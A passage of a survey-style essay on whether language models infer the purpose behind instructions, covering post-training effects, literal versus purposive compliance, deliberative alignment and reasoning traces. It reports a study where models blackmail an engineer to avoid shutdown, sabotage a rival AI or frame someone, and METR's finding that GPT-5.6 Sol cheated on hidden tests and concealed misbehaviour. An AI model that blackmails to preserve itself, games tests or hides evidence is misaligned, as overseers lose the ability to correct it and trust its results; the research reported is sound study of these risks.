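| OLMo-2-7B | SFT | 73.3 | 42.3 |
| OLMo-2-7B | DPO | 70.5 | 37.2 |
| OLMo-2-7B | Reinforcement learning | 70.5 | 24.4 |
| Tülu 3 8B | SFT | 76.5 | 46.2 |
| Tülu 3 8B | DPO | 73.7 | 14.1 |
| Tülu 3 8B | Reinforcement learning | 75.8 | 14.1 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | Base | 67.0 | 75.6 |
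| OLMo-3-7B-Think | SFT | 76.8 | 39.7 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | DPO | 75.1 | 53.8 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | Reinforcement learning | 74.7 | 32.1 |

SFT improved the understanding of indirect replies by 3.5 points in OLMo-2 and about 10 in OLMo-3. DPO did not improve it further in any of the three models, and the small drops after DPO could be due to chance. Yet GPT-4.1 preferred the DPO version's explanations to the SFT version's in 80% of comparisons for OLMo-2-7B and 68% for Tülu 3 8B, two of these three models.

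Better writing could account for this difference, as could a finer understanding of tone, which a yes-or-no test doesn't measure. Such a test checks whether a model can tell if the man is going to the gym, but not if he is joking. Yu and colleagues did find that more of the DPO versions' wins came from explanations that addressed social roles and politeness. Even so, the later stages don't seem to make models much better at working out what an indirect reply means.

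The results for "some" go the other way. In OLMo-3, the share of sentences in which the model took "some" to mean "not all" fell by almost half after SFT on examples of reasoning, and in Tülu 3 it fell by more than two thirds after DPO. Neither reading is wrong, because "some" is still literally true if all the boys play. But a customer who writes that some of her pans arrived scratched implies that others didn't, and an assistant would need to understand that to send the right number of replacements.

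The direction of the change depends on the training method. Reinforcement learning on mathematics, applied directly to the OLMo-3 base model, left its reading of "some" almost unchanged at 78.2%. A Qwen2.5 model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on reasoning written by its R1 model moved towards reading "some" as "not all", from 41.0% to 85.9%. Kou and colleagues compared finished versions without varying one ingredient at a time, so they can't say what in each stage caused the change. Their results do show that understanding implied meaning isn't a single skill that improves with each stage.

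### Does post-training create the skill or bring it out?

Linguists distinguish competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, how she uses it in particular conditions. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the distinction to models. A base model might have the competence to understand an indirect reply but perform badly because it doesn't treat a question as something to answer. Yu and colleagues' prompt already helped base models with this by starting with sample answers in the style of an assistant, and the models reached about 6 out of 10 without fine-tuning.

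Hewitt and colleagues found that very little training is needed to bring out a base model's general ability to follow instructions. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on about 1,000 good responses with the instructions removed, so the model never saw which response belonged to which request. A judge model then compared its answers with those of a copy given ordinary instruction tuning. The response-only model won 43.3% of the time, where 50% would be a tie, and the base model won 2.4%.

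The base model could apparently already match responses to instructions. It assigned the right response a higher probability than a response to a different instruction 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% for the instruction-tuned model. It failed to produce such responses because it assigned other continuations even higher probabilities.

Training on the wrong kind of response could still help. A model fine-tuned only on writing poems from their titles won 22.9% of its comparisons, and it wrote ordinary answers when the request had nothing to do with poetry. Training on chess games did not help. Hewitt and colleagues also hand-wrote three simple rules that made the base model more likely to end its answer as the answer got longer, less likely to repeat itself, and more or less likely to use 15 particular words. With these rules and no fine-tuning, the base model won 24.4%.

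These win rates are well below 50%, so ordinary instruction tuning adds something. They also measure whether a model gives a decent answer to a clear request, which is easier than working out an unstated meaning. Llama-2's developers may have included instructions in its pre-training text, but results were similar for an OLMo model whose developers had not deliberately included any.

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal states of six base models and their post-trained versions. The probes had to tell whether a statement containing a negation, such as "Copper is not a metal", was true, and they were right almost every time in every model. Several base models still answered badly when asked directly, but their post-trained versions answered well. For these models, post-training mostly taught them to use information they already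 had when answering.

Post-training could also weaken the connection between a model's internal states and its judgements. When Laubrock asked whether a person or an AI had written a German text, the internal states again contained the answer, but post-training made the models' own judgements worse on average. Neither test involves implied meaning, and a probe may find information the model could not easily use. Still, the pattern resembles the results for "some", where post-training shifted models' interpretations in either direction.

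There is also some evidence that training can add the skill, at least in small models. Sravanthi, Maharaj and colleagues (2025), in *Understand the Implication*, trained models of 1 to 2 billion parameters on indirect replies. Some models learned only the right answer, and others also learned a short explanation of how the reply implies it. The explanations raised accuracy by a further 11 points. This suggests that the models learned more than what kind of answer to give, since the answers alone should have been enough to teach that.

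The advantage of the explanations grew to 16 points on kinds of unstated meaning that were not in the training data, such as what a sentence takes for granted. That is more than we would expect from a model that had memorised typical indirect replies. But the models with explanations also wrote one before each test answer, so part of their advantage may come from that reasoning rather than from what they learned about implied meaning.

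No study seems to have applied Hewitt and colleagues' approach to implied meaning by fine-tuning a base model on something unrelated, such as poems, and then testing it on indirect replies. If that model did as well as a fully post-trained one, the skill must have come from pre-training. It would still be unclear whether the model infers what a speaker means or matches a familiar pattern, since its pre-training data contains many conversations in which people decline invitations by saying they have to work.

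## Training for literal compliance or for the reasons behind rules

Developers make different choices about how far a model should read beyond the words of an instruction. The cookware shop's owner would probably like an assistant that works out what she meant. A programmer whose software sends a model ten thousand requests a night may prefer one that does exactly what the prompt says, because a guess at the intent could break the next step. So a new model that reads instructions more literally than an old one is not necessarily worse at working out their purpose.

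### How developers describe their own models

According to its *GPT-4.1 Prompting Guide*, OpenAI trained this 2025 model to follow instructions "more closely and more literally" than its predecessors, which inferred people's intent more freely. Prompts written for older models may stop working because GPT-4.1 is less likely to infer rules that a prompt only implies. OpenAI advises developers to state the missing rule, and says one firm sentence is almost always enough.

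This training may have affected GPT-4.1's test scores. On Sirdeshmukh and Wetter's test of hidden requirements, it passed fewer than half as many requests as GPT-5. The test rewards inferring what users leave unstated, which OpenAI had trained GPT-4.1 to do less freely. But GPT-5 is also newer and reasons before it answers, so it's unclear how much of the gap comes from GPT-4.1's literalness.

OpenAI also describes the later GPT-5.5 as literal and thorough in interpreting prompts. Its current guide, *Using GPT-6.2*, describes a different habit in GPT-6.2 Astra, which may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear. OpenAI suggests telling it to make reasonable, reversible assumptions, state them, and keep working. The model should stop if the task changes significantly, it is blocked, or the user has a decision to make, and before doing anything irreversible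 or destructive.

A model that stops to ask for confirmation has at least treated the wording as unclear, while a literal model just follows it. But asking works only if the person who can answer is there, and the man with the rival brand's pan can't tell the assistant why the shop's owner wrote her rule.

Anthropic's guidance also varies by model. Its *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8* says that this model reads prompts literally, particularly when the effort setting, which controls how much work the model puts into an answer, is low. It doesn't extend an instruction from one item to the next or infer requests that nobody made. If the shop owner asks for prices in pounds in the first product description, the second may use dollars. Anthropic considers this an advantage for operators who have tuned their prompts carefully and want predictable results.

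Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* says that, with this more capable model, a brief instruction now works as well as a list of every behaviour to avoid. But Fable 5 occasionally does things that nobody requested, such as drafting an email. Anthropic warns that Claude Opus 5 can also widen a task or apply its own view of what the task should be. A model that guesses at intentions can be expected to make these mistakes, while a literal one can be expected to make mistakes such as refusing the lid question.

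For Fable 5, Anthropic suggests pausing in much the same cases as OpenAI does for GPT-6.2. Both companies make the decision depend largely on how much harm a wrong guess would do. For example, a wrong guess matters less when an assistant drafts an email, which it can discard, than when it names a cheaper shop, which it can't take back.

All of this comes from companies describing their own products, mostly without measurements and often with programming in mind. It is better evidence of what developers want than of what models do. Still, it is a reason to be cautious about treating a difference between two releases as a difference in ability.

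### Ability and disposition

A model's ability to infer an instruction's purpose is separate from its disposition to act on that purpose. For example, according to Anthropic's guidance on Opus 4.8, if a developer asks the model to review code but to be conservative or report only serious problems, it may investigate the code as thoroughly as before, find the bugs, and then leave out those it judges too minor.

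As a made-up example, suppose a program contains 100 bugs and the review prompt says "be conservative." An older model finds 60 bugs and reports 55. Opus 4.8 finds 80 but reports only 35 because it decides the other 45 are too minor. A test that counts reported bugs would suggest that Opus 4.8 is worse at finding them, when it is better. The developer may have written "be conservative" only because an earlier model raised too many false alarms. If so, Opus 4.8 has followed the words of the instruction but missed its purpose.

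The shop owner could separate the two by first asking the assistant why a shop might ban talk of competitors' products. If it says that the shop doesn't want to send customers to rivals, but then refuses the lid question, it had the ability to infer the rule's purpose and didn't use it. The rule about copper pans would again be a better test, because the assistant could give the usual reason for a common ban by matching a familiar pattern.

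She could also add a general line to the system prompt, such as "Where an instruction doesn't fit the case, follow the reason behind it". The line allows the assistant to act on purposes without telling it what they are. If the assistant then answers the lid question and still declines to name cheaper sellers, it was already able to work out the purpose. OpenAI's single clarifying sentence instead supplies the missing rule, which a template matcher could also follow.

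Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, its general guide to its current models, includes two opposing sample instructions. One tells the model to infer the most useful likely action when the user's intent is unclear, and take it. The other tells it to offer information and recommendations until the user explicitly asks for changes. If both work as Anthropic intends, one paragraph can change whether the same model acts or waits to be asked, so a test without a system prompt measures only its default behavior.

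The same guide recommends explaining instructions. In Anthropic's example, "NEVER use ellipses" works less well than adding that a text-to-speech engine will read the response aloud and can't pronounce them. Anthropic says the model can generalise from the explanation. It might also avoid tables and emoticons, for example, which the rule doesn't mention. Anthropic also says Fable 5 tends to do better when it knows the intent behind a request than when it has to infer it. This is sensible advice for the shop's owner, but it also implies that even a strong model's guesses about purpose are less reliable than an explanation.

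Anthropic has applied this thinking to Claude Code, its programming assistant. In Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), Thariq Shihipar reports that the company removed over 80% of the assistant's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. The old prompt told the model to write no comments by default, and never more than one short line. That rule was wrong for users who wanted documentation and for code that needed a longer explanation. The new prompt tells the model to match the surrounding code, including how many comments it has.

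The new line is closer to the old rule's purpose, and the model has to judge each case. But the 80% figure overstates how many rules became unnecessary, because Anthropic moved some of the instructions into tool descriptions and into files that the model loads when needed. Coding evaluations usually check whether a program works, so they may miss bad comments. The model can also see the surrounding code, whereas if the shop's owner deleted her line about competitors, the assistant would have no way to tell that she cared.

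### Deliberative alignment

Developers can also try to change a model's disposition in training. In ordinary preference optimisation, the model has to learn any rule behind people's preferences on its own. In 2024, Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, which trains a model to check a request against written safety rules in its reasoning before it answers.

*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes a version of the method in which a strong model teaches a weaker one. The strong model receives each request together with the relevant rules, and writes out its reasoning and a response. The developers then delete the rules from the data, use another model to filter out poor examples, and train the weaker model on the rest. Because the weaker model never sees the rules next to the request, it has to learn to supply them itself.

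This trains models on rules more than on reasons. A model could learn to recall that it must not help with weapons, and check whether a request involves one, without considering what the rule is meant to protect. Whether it also learns the rule's purpose depends partly on whether the written rules include reasons. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) adds example cases to the rules, which can show where a rule stops applying when its text doesn't specify this.

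It is also unclear how much the written reasoning contributes. *ThinkSafe* (2026) removed the reasoning from the refusals in its training data but kept it in the ordinary answers. The effect differed between models. In the smallest Qwen3 model, the average safety score changed by less than three points, and the general reasoning score fell from 44% to 42%. A model that learns to refuse without reasoning may refuse nearly as well, at least on plainly harmful requests.

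Anthropic describes the values and behaviour it wants from its Claude models mainly in a constitution, which it says plays a crucial role in training (*Claude's Constitution*). The earlier version concentrated on explicit principles and guardrails, according to *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (Axios, 2026). In January 2026, Anthropic replaced it with one meant to teach the model "how to think, not just what to do" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles*). The practical argument for the change is that developers cannot foresee and train on every situation a model will meet, so the training has to carry over to new ones.

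### Training on behaviour, with and without reasons

Adding reasons to training data doesn't always help. *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025) found that written explanations considerably improved results on some difficult tasks, but helped less or even distracted models on simpler ones. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025) compared several ways of training on explanations, and only one consistently beat training on the correct answers alone.

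*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) studied reward models, which stand in for human judges in preference optimisation. One version learned only which response was better, and another also learned the reasons for the judgement. The researchers measured how well each model's own reasons agreed with human ones. After training on outcomes alone, agreement fell by 3.97% on the kind of data used in training and by 7.08% on a different kind. After training on reasons too, it rose by 12.13% on the first kind but only 1.4% on the second.

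The most direct comparison is Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to stop its models from misbehaving in three fictional dilemmas. In the first, the model is an agent in a company and reads emails showing that an engineer is having an affair and is about to shut it down. It can blackmail him. In the second, it can sabotage a competing AI's research, and in the third, it can frame somebody for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in 22% of runs, averaged over the three.

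They first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of the assistant behaving well in dilemmas much like those in the test, but the rate fell only to 15%.

They then made new examples by generating responses with an added instruction that encouraged the model to think openly about what was right, and they removed this instruction before training. The assistant turned down the unethical option in both sets, but in the new set it spent more of its answer on its values and obligations. The rate fell to about 3%.

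In the last set of conversations, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant gives advice. One user manages security for a regional power grid, where a person must approve any automatic defence that could affect more than 10% of the network. The rule dates from an incident in which an automatic response cut off 47,000 customers. Attackers now exploit the approval delay, and he asks how far to raise the limit. The assistant works from the reason for the rule. It declines to name a number, asks what went wrong in the original incident, and suggests ways to speed up approval without removing it.

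| Training data | Size (tokens) | Unethical option taken (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None of the sets below | | 22 |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour | 30 million | 15 |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour and more discussion of values | about 29 million | about 3 |
| The same kind of data, larger set | about 85 million | about 1 |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | about 1 |

The advice set did as well as the largest set of similar dilemmas with a twenty-eighth of the text, even though the test required the model to act itself, using software tools. The model trained on the advice set also had the best overall score on a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour, where the models trained on the similar dilemmas had generally not improved. Kutasov and colleagues report the same pattern in released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed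 anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer training.

So the gain persisted in situations unlike the training set, as we would expect from a qualitative shift but not from template matching. This is the strongest evidence of its kind, but three features of the experiment weaken it.

First, the advice set looks nothing like the test but covers the same moral issues. To generate the conversations, the researchers began by telling a model they were worried that the assistant might take extreme action to advance its own interests, then asked for principles relevant to that problem.

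Second, the comparison doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of giving reasons. The assistant in the plainer examples also gives some, as when it refuses to sabotage a rival system because that would compromise its integrity. The better examples differ in how much reasoning they contain, but also in the values they express, because the added instruction told the model to be transparent and to leave final decisions to people. With the advice set, the most important step in preparing the data was the last, in which a model rewrote each response to fit the constitution better. Without that step, the rate was 19%. But the rewriting could have improved the advice as well as the explanation. A cleaner test would train one model on the finished responses and another on the same recommendations without the explanations.

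Third, the tests count only harmful actions, so, like one-sided tests of unstated conditions, they can't detect a model that has become cautious about everything. To find out whether the model had learned the purpose of the principles, the researchers would also need dilemmas in which a bold action is right, such as reading a colleague's private messages with her permission.

Other results from the same research suggest that the range of training situations still matters. Kutasov and colleagues took ordinary chat exercises used in reinforcement learning, added software tools that the model didn't need, and made the system prompts more varied, while keeping the users' requests the same. Training on these exercises made the model improve faster on the dilemmas, by a small but significant amount. If the original training had taught the principle itself, the presence of tools shouldn't have mattered.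 The model's good behaviour seems to have depended partly on the chat format.

Kutasov and colleagues used a different method, teaching the model about the constitution before any chat training. They trained it on invented documents that discuss the constitution and on stories about AI systems that act in line with it and explain their decisions. In one comparison, this lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. But the trained models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, so they had learned the constitution's contents without fully adopting them.

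The experiments come from one company and used mainly its mid-sized and small models. They also concern broad ethical principles, which are quite different from a shop's instructions. Nobody seems to have run the equivalent experiment for operators' instructions. It would train one model on odd business rules with correct responses and another on the same rules with reasons added, then test both on new rules whose wording and purpose conflict.

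### A model that cheats on its tests

So far, acting on a purpose has meant doing what the instruction's author wants, but a model could also understand what the author wants and do something else.

METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, found a possible case when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. Many of METR's tasks involve writing software that must pass tests the model can't see. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests, and in one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR counts this as cheating because the model exploited faults in the test setup or did things the task didn't allow. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by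 any public model it had evaluated with the same software.

The result depends on how METR treats these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Attempt discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | |

METR considers none of these a robust measure of what the model can do. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, although both come from the same runs, and the difference reflects how the model behaved as well as what it could do.

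Some evidence suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol may have known the tasks were there to measure its skill and ignored this. METR observed that the model reasoned about the evaluation environment, and says that it concealed misbehaviour. OpenAI had also reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. Hiding something suggests that the model expected somebody to object.

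But METR didn't test whether the model understood the purpose of its tasks, and it focused on capabilities rather than motives. A model can work out how a program assigns scores without working out why somebody wrote it. The model may instead have learned from reinforcement learning that passing the tests is the goal, much as Pyatkin and colleagues' model learned to repeat the required keywords without answering the question. In that case, it would be skilfully following a familiar pattern. When the model used a method that a task explicitly ruled out, it also broke the wording of the instruction, so the wording and the purpose didn't conflict as they do in the guide dog example.

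METR adds that its prompts and the wording of its tasks can affect how often a model cheats. An experiment could therefore use two versions of each task, one in which the hidden tests are part of an examination and one in which the user has lost them and wants them recovered. A model that understood the purpose and was disposed to act on it would look for the tests only in the second version. If a model looked for them in both, asking it whether the examiner would accept the result could help show whether it had misunderstood the purpose or disregarded it.

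## Does reasoning before answering help?

A reasoning model often discusses an instruction in its written reasoning, or trace, before it answers. When the man asks whether the shop's lid fits a rival's pan, the assistant might write that the owner presumably doesn't want to send customers elsewhere, and that selling the man a lid wouldn't do that. It might then help him or refuse anyway, and the discussion is useful to the shop only if it changes the answer.

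### Answers with and without reasoning

The first large comparison suggested that reasoning makes models worse at following instructions. *When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models, each with and without a request to reason step by step before answering. It used IFEval with loose scoring and ComplexBench, a set of 1,150 instructions in which a response that fails one requirement also fails any that build on it. The score on both is the share of requirements that the responses met.

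Li, Yu and colleagues report that, with reasoning, 13 of 14 models did worse on IFEval and all 14 did worse on ComplexBench. The table shows IFEval scores for six of these models and the effect of four remedies.

| Model | No reasoning | Reasoning | With worked examples | With a second look | Model chooses when to reason | Classifier chooses when to reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.6 | 90.2 | 89.3 | 92.1 | 90.4 | 90.4 |
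| Llama-3.1-70B | 85.6 | 77.3 | 44.5 | 84.3 | 77.3 | 83.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.2 | 59.0 | 36.8 | 65.1 | 59.0 | 69.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.6 | 57.7 | 63.4 | 74.3 | 59.7 | 68.8 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 53.0 | 56.4 | 32.0 | 55.6 | 33.1 | 55.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 49.0 | 40.7 | 13.1 | 34.9 | 45.7 | 47.5 |

Reasoning before answering consistently lowered scores, but the size of the drop varied a lot. Llama-3-8B lost 16 points, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost less than half a point. Models trained to reason also lost little. DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.3% on IFEval against 85.2% for DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason at length, and the two were 0.1 points apart on ComplexBench. So the large losses came mostly from asking models to reason when they had little training in it.

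Li, Yu and colleagues also read all the IFEval prompts and over 1,000 from ComplexBench. Reasoning helped models produce valid JSON, for example, or use the letter q six times. It hurt when a model planned its content carefully but lost track of a simple limit, such as a maximum word count. It also hurt when the model added a well-meant extra, such as an English explanation in a reply that had to be entirely in another language.

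Li, Yu and colleagues think reasoning can make answers worse because it draws the model's attention away from the requirements. Attention is the set of weights that determines how much each earlier word contributes to the next one. They averaged the weight on the words that state a requirement while the model wrote its answer. This average was usually lower after reasoning, and it fell further when reasoning had made the answer worse.

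Some of that fall is automatic, because the attention weights on all earlier words add up to one. If a model spread them evenly, each word in a 100-word prompt would get 1/100, but only 1/1,000 after the model had written 900 words of reasoning. The model may also attend to a requirement that it has copied into its trace, and the measure doesn't count attention to that copy. The difference between good and bad cases is better evidence, although Li, Yu and colleagues show it in detail only for a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

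The four remedies had mixed results:

- **Worked examples** put corrected reasoning and answers in the prompt. They often made things much worse, perhaps because only four examples fitted and they came from other models' outputs.
- **A second look** lets the model review its reasoning and answer and revise them. This helped 11 of 14 models on IFEval but hurt 10 of 14 on ComplexBench.
- **Letting the model choose** whether to reason helped every model on ComplexBench, though models tended to reason more often than they needed to.
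- **A classifier**, a separate model trained on half of the prompts, predicts when reasoning will help. It recovered the most overall, but each model needs its own.

Even with the classifier, Llama-3-8B and nine other models scored lower on IFEval than they did without reasoning. The second look, which adds reasoning instead of removing it, raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-7B above their scores without reasoning. Models seem to be better at using reasoning to check a finished draft against a list of requirements than to plan one, at least if they are capable enough to spot their own mistakes.

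### Which rules benefit

Asking a model to reason changes the prompt as well as the amount of reasoning. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) avoids changing both at once by using Qwen3 models, whose thinking mode developers can switch on or off without changing the model or the task. With thinking on, the five sizes scored between 0.6 and 3.5 points lower on IFEval. Among Tencent's Hunyuan models, three of four sizes scored higher and the other's score stayed the same.

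These small averages hide larger changes in both directions. With Qwen3-8B, thinking turned about 28 of the 541 prompts from a fail into a pass and about 35 from a pass into a fail, a net loss of seven prompts, or 1.3%. Some results would change after any small edit to a prompt, so not all of these changes are evidence of an effect of thinking.

But the changes depended on the type of rule. Thinking raised scores by 5.3 points on rules that require counting or coordination across the whole answer, and lowered them by 8.5 points on rules about exact form, which a single stray comma can break. Senthil Kumar sorted the rules into these groups partly by how Qwen3 did on them, so the sorting partly produced the pattern in Qwen3. The Hunyuan models are a fairer test because he sorted the rules before looking at those models' results. All four improved by 11 to 20 points on the counting and coordination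 rules and got worse by 5 to 10 points on the exact-form rules.

Part of the loss on exact form came from longer answers. When Senthil Kumar compared only answers of similar length, the loss shrank to about two points. *SyntaxBench* (2026) found similarly mixed results on tasks that involve individual letters. Thinking made Qwen3.6-27B worse at recognising palindromes and made almost no difference to Gemma 4 31B.

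The general warning from 2025 applies only weakly to newer models. Thinking no longer lowers their performance much on average, and it can help, but it still hurts on rules that are easy to understand and easy to break. These rules seldom test whether a model infers an instruction's purpose. Thinking helped more on Inverse IFEval, whose requests conflict with models' usual behavior.

### When a model solves the familiar problem instead

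The most worrying result about deliberation comes from problems that look familiar but aren't. In a well-known puzzle, each pair of rabbits produces a new pair every month from its second month on, so the number of pairs runs 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, made the rabbits "permanently infertile", so there is only ever one pair. A model answering without long reasoning got this right. A reasoning model rejected the plain reading as trivial, interpreted the infertility as temporary, and worked out the usual sequence.

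The model was still matching a template as it reasoned. It read the words that changed the puzzle and used its reasoning to explain them away. Another puzzle included a statement that it was not the Tower of Hanoi, a classic puzzle with discs and pegs, and a model treated that statement as a typing error.

Jang, Kim and colleagues wrote 80 such puzzles from ten familiar ones. They also had a language model check whether the start of each response accounted for the puzzle's actual conditions. The table gives both results as percentages.

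| Models compared (without and with long reasoning) | Correct without | Correct with | Took account of the conditions without | Took account of the conditions with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.7 | 37.2 | 84.2 | 96.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.5 | 38.0 | 86.2 | 97.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3 | 52.8 | 89.3 | 79.7 |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 54.0 | 50.6 | 80.0 | 97.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9 | 65.6 | 94.1 | 94.1 |
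| Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B | 30.2 | 38.4 | 73.0 | 97.7 |

Qwen3-32B took account of the conditions more often with thinking on, but got the answer right much less often. Gemini 2.5 Flash barely changed with thinking on, and QwQ-32B did better than the model it was built from. The prompts told every model to reason step by step, so the comparison is between short and long reasoning, not between reasoning and none.

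To see how a trace goes wrong, Jang, Kim and colleagues compared each of its paragraphs with a solution to the original problem and one to the altered problem. They measured contamination as the share of paragraphs closer to the original solution. Accuracy held up until contamination reached about 40% and then fell sharply. In traces that led to wrong answers, contamination grew as the reasoning went on.

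Cutting off Qwen3-32B's reasoning after 2,000 tokens raised its score on altered competition mathematics problems from 29.6% to 51.5%, but lowered its score on the original problems from 72.8% to 28.7%. A developer can't fix the model's habit of returning to familiar solutions just by shortening its reasoning, because it needs long reasoning for hard problems. Telling the model that the problem contained no typing errors helped somewhat, but it often still went back to the familiar solution.

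Models newer than those of 2025 still have this habit, though it doesn't depend on long reasoning. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 30 riddles and on versions with the trick removed. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, and the answer is that Friday is his horse. In the altered version, he leaves on Monday, and the answer is just that three days have passed. The models got 84.9% of the real riddles right but only 50.7% of the altered ones. People did better on the altered versions, getting 80.5% of them right, compared with 50.5% of the real riddles.

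The better a model remembered a riddle's text, the more likely it was to get the altered version wrong, as we would expect from template matching. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception, and usually gave the straightforward answer when the alteration removed the trick. All nine models answered with thinking off, so we can't tell from this test whether reasoning first would have improved or worsened their answers.

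### Conflicting, changing and incomplete instructions

Reasoning has helped most clearly when a prompt contains conflicting instructions. In *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models short programming tasks with 12 instructions about style, such as whether to indent with two spaces, four spaces or tabs. Each instruction had a priority number, and when two conflicted, the model had to follow the one with the higher priority. GPT-5.4 passed 15.5% of the tasks with no reasoning and 60.9% at high reasoning effort.

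The two Claude models, by contrast, did worse at low effort than with thinking off, then recovered at medium and high effort. With thinking off, they worked through each conflict in the visible answer, but at low effort they didn't. Turning off a model's thinking mode therefore doesn't always stop it from reasoning, which complicates comparisons between thinking on and thinking off.

Longer reasoning traces were not more accurate. GPT-5.4 typically wrote about 1,000 tokens and ranked first of 13 models on these tasks, while the largest Qwen3.5 model wrote about 7,000 and ranked ninth. The extra length was mostly repeated checking that didn't change the answer. The prompt also states every priority, so the model only has to keep track of them and doesn't have to work out the reason for an instruction, such as why a user wants tabs.

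When an operator's instructions in the system prompt clash with a customer's request, models should normally put the system prompt first. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, used reasoning traces to find where models fail at this. A model can leave the relevant instruction out of its reasoning, include it but prioritize the wrong instruction, or reach the right decision and then write an answer that doesn't follow it.

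The mix of failures varied by model and task. On rules about the form of the answer, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6-35B increasingly left the system prompt's rule out of their reasoning as Kariyappa and Suh inserted more chat between the rule and the request. More reasoning can't help if it never includes the rule. On attempts to extract protected information, Qwen mostly failed by prioritizing the wrong instruction, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly failed by making the right decision and then writing an answer that broke it.

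Models can also get better at handling conflicting instructions without reasoning first. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) describes training models to reason about such conflicts before answering. Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, instead trained two small models with thinking switched off. They used odd pairs of commands. In one, the system prompt says to put the user's message inside tags, and the user asks to change the case of the letters in the system prompt.

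Chen and colleagues divided each model's score on tasks with a conflict by its score on the same tasks without one. This ratio rose by 34.3 points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 for Gemma 4 12B on four benchmarks of more realistic conflicts, including some in other languages. The training examples did not resemble those tests, so the models had learned more than a set of templates. But they may have learned only to treat whatever a user writes as material to process, which would be a poor rule for an assistant meant to help customers. In a few cases, models scored higher with a conflict than without one, which Chen and colleagues count as excessive caution.

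Reasoning helped less when users changed their requests during a conversation. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) compared GPT-5.1's instant and reasoning modes in such conversations, using school mathematics and database queries. The reasoning mode did slightly worse on the mathematics and at best slightly better on the database queries. The paper suggests that training teaches models to use everything in the conversation, whereas these tasks required them to discard some of it.

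Less reasoning may even be better when instructions are incomplete. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that rewarding efficient reasoning made models better at withholding an answer when a task left out something they needed. That fits the results on Inverse IFEval, where thinking made Qwen3 worse at pointing out mistakes in a question. A long reasoning trace gives a model more chances to guess the missing information.

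### Instructions about the reasoning itself

Users can also give instructions about the reasoning trace. Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonIF*, paired each of 300 mathematics and science questions with one of six such instructions, for example to reason only in French, without commas or entirely in capital letters. They tested six open models, because the companies behind closed models don't show full traces.

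The models followed the instruction in an average of 15.6% of their reasoning traces, and even the best, a Qwen3-235B version built for reasoning, did so in only 25.0%. When Kwon and colleagues asked the same models to write their reasoning in the main response under the same rules, the average was 57.3%. Results also varied by instruction. DeepSeek-R1 always reasoned in the requested language, but no model wrote its trace in capital letters or in JSON.

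A model that breaks instructions about its reasoning trace may still do what the user asked, because most requests concern the answer, and a trace full of commas can still lead to a good one. Kwon and colleagues suggest that training causes these failures, since reinforcement learning rewards correct final answers with little regard for how the trace looks. A model could therefore follow the shop owner's instructions very well and still score close to zero on this test.

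Kwon and colleagues tried two ways to make reasoning traces follow instructions. Telling a model that its trace had broken the rule and letting it try again raised compliance by 16.6 points on average, but no model reached 45%. Some of the gain came from second traces being shorter and so incidentally meeting the word limit. Fine-tuning GPT-OSS-20B on 238 corrected traces raised its compliance from 11% to 27%, while its accuracy on the questions fell from 77% to 73%. With more training, compliance reached 44% and accuracy fell to 68%.

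### What a trace shows about the answer

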